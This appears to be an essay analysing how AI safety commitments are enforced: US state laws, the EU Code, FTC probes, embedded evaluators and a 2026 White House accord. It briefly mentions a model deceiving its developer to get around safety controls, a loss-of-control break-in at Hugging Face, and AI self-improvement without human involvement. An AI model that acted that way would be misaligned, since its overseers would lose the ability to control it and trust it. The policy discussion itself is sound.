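A safety promise is harder to drop if the company needs somebody else's permission. People who believe that only outside enforcement binds want a government to hold that power, because it can bind every rival at once. Amodei, whose company withdrew the best-known pledge, now makes a similar argument. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that self-regulation can't be a complete solution, because "the defection of one company" is enough to endanger the public.

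In theory, a law improves on a pledge in two ways. It is hard to amend, because no company's board can repeal it. It also reduces the gain from cheating. In the earlier example, a company broke its promise because a rival's launch had raised the gain from doing so above the expected punishment. A law that also held the rival back would have prevented this.

This argument assumes that the government sets a rule, checks whether companies follow it and punishes those that don't. But the American laws passed so far mostly require companies to write their own rules and follow them.

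### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, what it does in that case, how it protects model weights and how it manages models it uses only internally. The company must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, and it may not make materially false or misleading statements about following its framework.

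SB 53 makes it more expensive for a company to break a rule in its framework, but it doesn't say where the danger thresholds should be or when a company must stop. A company can also change its framework, and only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore delete a promise to pause, carry on training and publish its reasons a few weeks later.

Even breaking a rule isn't very expensive. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation of the RAISE Act, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A public finding that a company had lied about safety would probably hurt it more than the fine.

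The law still bars a company from leaving a promise in its framework and quietly ignoring it. It also protects employees who report a violation or a serious danger, so a company that ignores its framework is more likely to get caught. But Anthropic now keeps a separate compliance framework for its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note. The duty to comply may not cover a promise that appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy but not in the compliance framework, although the ban on misleading statements might.

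Companies must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. A model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could plausibly argue that the break-in fell outside the definition.

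New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies much of the California law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains the main differences. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator can issue further rules, including extra reporting requirements. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Members of the public can't sue under the act.

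Companies can't repeal New York's RAISE Act or California's SB 53, but the industry helped shape both laws, and lawmakers originally wanted stricter ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the final amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million. The final act also dropped outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, writes that the text the governor signed in December 2025 had been weakened partly because of pressure from the technology industry. In California, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year before signing SB 53, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

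### The European Code

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to do so. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Act some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

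Under the Code, each company sets and must justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. Measure 4.2 then lets the company continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable. If the risks aren't acceptable, the company must reduce them first, and withhold or withdraw the model if necessary. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February 2026, and Anthropic can't delete it from the Code. It could stop being a signatory, but the Act would still apply.

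A company could loosen its own criteria instead. But it has to send its framework and any updates to the European Commission's AI Office, which can ask for more information and run its own tests on the model. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3 percent would be about $2 billion.

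| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| Must a company stop at some level of danger? | Only if its own framework says so | Only if its own framework says so | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable |
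| Can it rewrite its framework? | Yes, with a published justification | Yes, if it publishes the new version | Yes, but the Commission can challenge the result |

The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how firmly it will act. The Act also mainly concerns models that companies offer in Europe, so it may do little about a model that a developer uses only internally in California. Developers increasingly keep their strongest models in-house for months.

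### Consumer and securities law

Older laws against misleading people can cover promises that no AI law mentions. The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business conduct. If a company tells customers that it tests every model for dangerous abilities but doesn't, the statement may be deceptive even though nobody required the tests.

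The FTC began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed both in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also wants the companies' marketing materials, presumably to compare what they told the public with what they did. On the same day, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot.

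On 26 October, while Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives. It also demanded testimony from people at other AI companies. Anthropic had warned investors that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to its models' design (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). The FTC has not brought a case against any of these companies, so the inquiry shows how an agency can investigate a safety promise but not yet whether it can enforce one.

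The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order forbidding further deception and can seek heavy penalties if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A seven-year gap between order and penalty would be long relative to the pace of AI development.

A bigger limitation is that these laws punish misleading statements, and openly changing a policy isn't misleading. If Anthropic had kept advertising its promise to pause while ignoring it, the FTC might have had a good case. Anthropic instead withdrew the promise publicly and explained why, which leaves much less to sue over. A company that never promises anything specific is even less likely to be sued successfully, so strict enforcement could encourage vaguer promises.

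Securities law gave Anthropic a reason to tell investors that it had reached its threshold for automated research, but it has a similar gap. A prospectus that frankly warns of catastrophic risks protects the company from shareholder lawsuits without making its models safer.

### Evaluators inside the company

All of these laws depend on somebody finding out what a company has done. In September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. The evaluators would check whether the company was following its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei says it had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Such an evaluator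 at OpenAI could have alerted people outside the company in the summer of 2026, when responders saw no need to stop a suspicious internal test.

Amodei compares Anthropic's evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, and the government can act on what they find. Anthropic's evaluators are there because Anthropic invited them. They make it more likely that outsiders will hear about a broken promise, but they can't punish the company for it.

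Who chooses and pays the evaluators also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to pick and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013, in which they assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors under the old system tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when the real figure was higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

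Anthropic proposed something similar for AI in June 2026. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers can't choose the most lenient one. Evaluators would have no financial ties to the companies they assess. The Gujarat auditors had the advantage of measuring smoke against a fixed legal limit, whereas AI evaluators don't yet have an agreed limit or a reliable way to measure how close a model is to it.

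### Slowing down together

Embedded evaluators were the first of three steps in Amodei's September essay. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. The third was for those governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. In November he turned the domestic part into five principles for legislation, which Stanton summarises:

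1. Developers would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit, such as the legal waiting period he has suggested, would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement.
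5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The second and fifth proposals would go far beyond current American law. Williams and Freund had complained in early 2026 that Anthropic was pushing for regulation less than its own reasoning implied it should, and these proposals partly address that complaint.

Companies can't easily take the fifth step by themselves. US competition law forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models closely resembles that. A good motive may not make it legal. An engineers' association once banned competitive bidding, saying that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the association couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous, and that such arguments belonged before Congress. Amodei concedes that some forms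 of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Companies take less legal risk if each announces its own waiting period, as Anthropic did, or if they jointly ask Congress for a law. Sharing testing methods is also less likely to cause legal trouble than sharing a release date. But in the race models, the most useful arrangement is for each company to be careful on condition that the others are, and negotiating that arrangement is legally risky. A government could avoid this problem by ordering all of them to wait.

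OpenAI also says it wants to pace development, according to Mowshowitz. It published its own proposal for federal rules in 2026, eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup* (2026) found that OpenAI had worked out preemption, in which federal law overrides state laws, in much more detail than how to measure danger, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If Congress enacted preemption first, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be overridden before there were federal rules to replace them.

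Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also says, in passages that Mowshowitz quotes and agrees with, that following the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let federal law displace state law only on the specific safety matters it covers. Anthropic and OpenAI both ask for regulation, but for now OpenAI's version could leave developers with fewer enforceable duties than they have today.

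### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them.

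The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then.

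A company that misses these dates breaks no law and owes no fine, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company could also meet the December deadline just by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question even though she runs a firm that sells such assessments and has an interest in the answer. Outside certification made no clear difference to the chemical industry's code.

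The administration has ways to punish a company that misses a deadline. Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also chairs the FTC, which is already investigating two of the signatories. The FTC might accuse a company of deception if it claimed to have met the accord when it hadn't. After the Pentagon dispute, no AI company can assume that annoying this government will have only minor consequences. But this pressure depends on the administration's changing priorities, and it can serve purposes unrelated to safety.

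The accord leaves room for its measures to become law later. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, presented it as companies accepting responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

### Governments that want to win

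Basu's reading points to the most serious difficulty with outside enforcement, which is that a government that hopes to win the AI race has some of the same incentives as the companies it regulates. The Trump administration has pressed for faster development. According to Mondaq, it has also issued an executive order that suggests several ways to attack state AI laws, including through the FTC. The FTC, which investigates whether companies kept their promises, could therefore also help weaken the laws that make some of those promises compulsory.

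A more cautious Congress might not change this soon. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and say AI regulation will be a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that Democrats will try to regulate AI but the administration will veto what they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

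Strong enforcement powers also put careful companies at risk, because an official who can block a dangerous model can also block one from a company the president dislikes. Anthropic told investors to expect a disproportionate amount of government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. Amodei's second principle is meant to prevent such misuse by requiring a defined procedure instead of "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Procedures help, but challenging such a decision in court can be slow and uncertain, as the Pentagon dispute showed.

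Supporters of regulation can reply that companies answer to several governments with different aims. While the federal government was promoting growth, California sued OpenAI, Delaware investigated it and the European Commission gained the power to fine it. A company that persuades one of them not to enforce its rules still has to deal with the others. This makes preemption important, because if a weaker federal law replaced state law, a company could escape most of its American obligations by persuading the federal government alone.

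They can also reply that weak laws can be strengthened. SB 53 has already made safety frameworks a legal duty, as some of their designers had hoped. Legislators can now raise the fines, set minimum thresholds or require companies to wait before changes to their frameworks take effect. Even a 90-day wait would stop a company from dropping a promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

No American or European law can bind a developer that works and sells its models elsewhere. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and a law slows American progress by a quarter. If Chinese developers keep their pace, the lead shrinks by three months a year and is gone in less than three years. Amodei proposes slowing China too, by restricting its access to chips and data centres and by protecting American models from theft and copying. If those measures also slowed Chinese progress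 by a quarter, the lead would last.

They may not work that well, and they might lead China to invest more in its own chips. But the example assumes that Chinese developers gain nothing from American progress. To the extent that they copy American models, slowing the leaders slows them too. The two governments have also begun to cooperate a little by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a step Amodei welcomed in his November essay. An agreement to slow down would go much further, and would need inspections that neither country has yet accepted.
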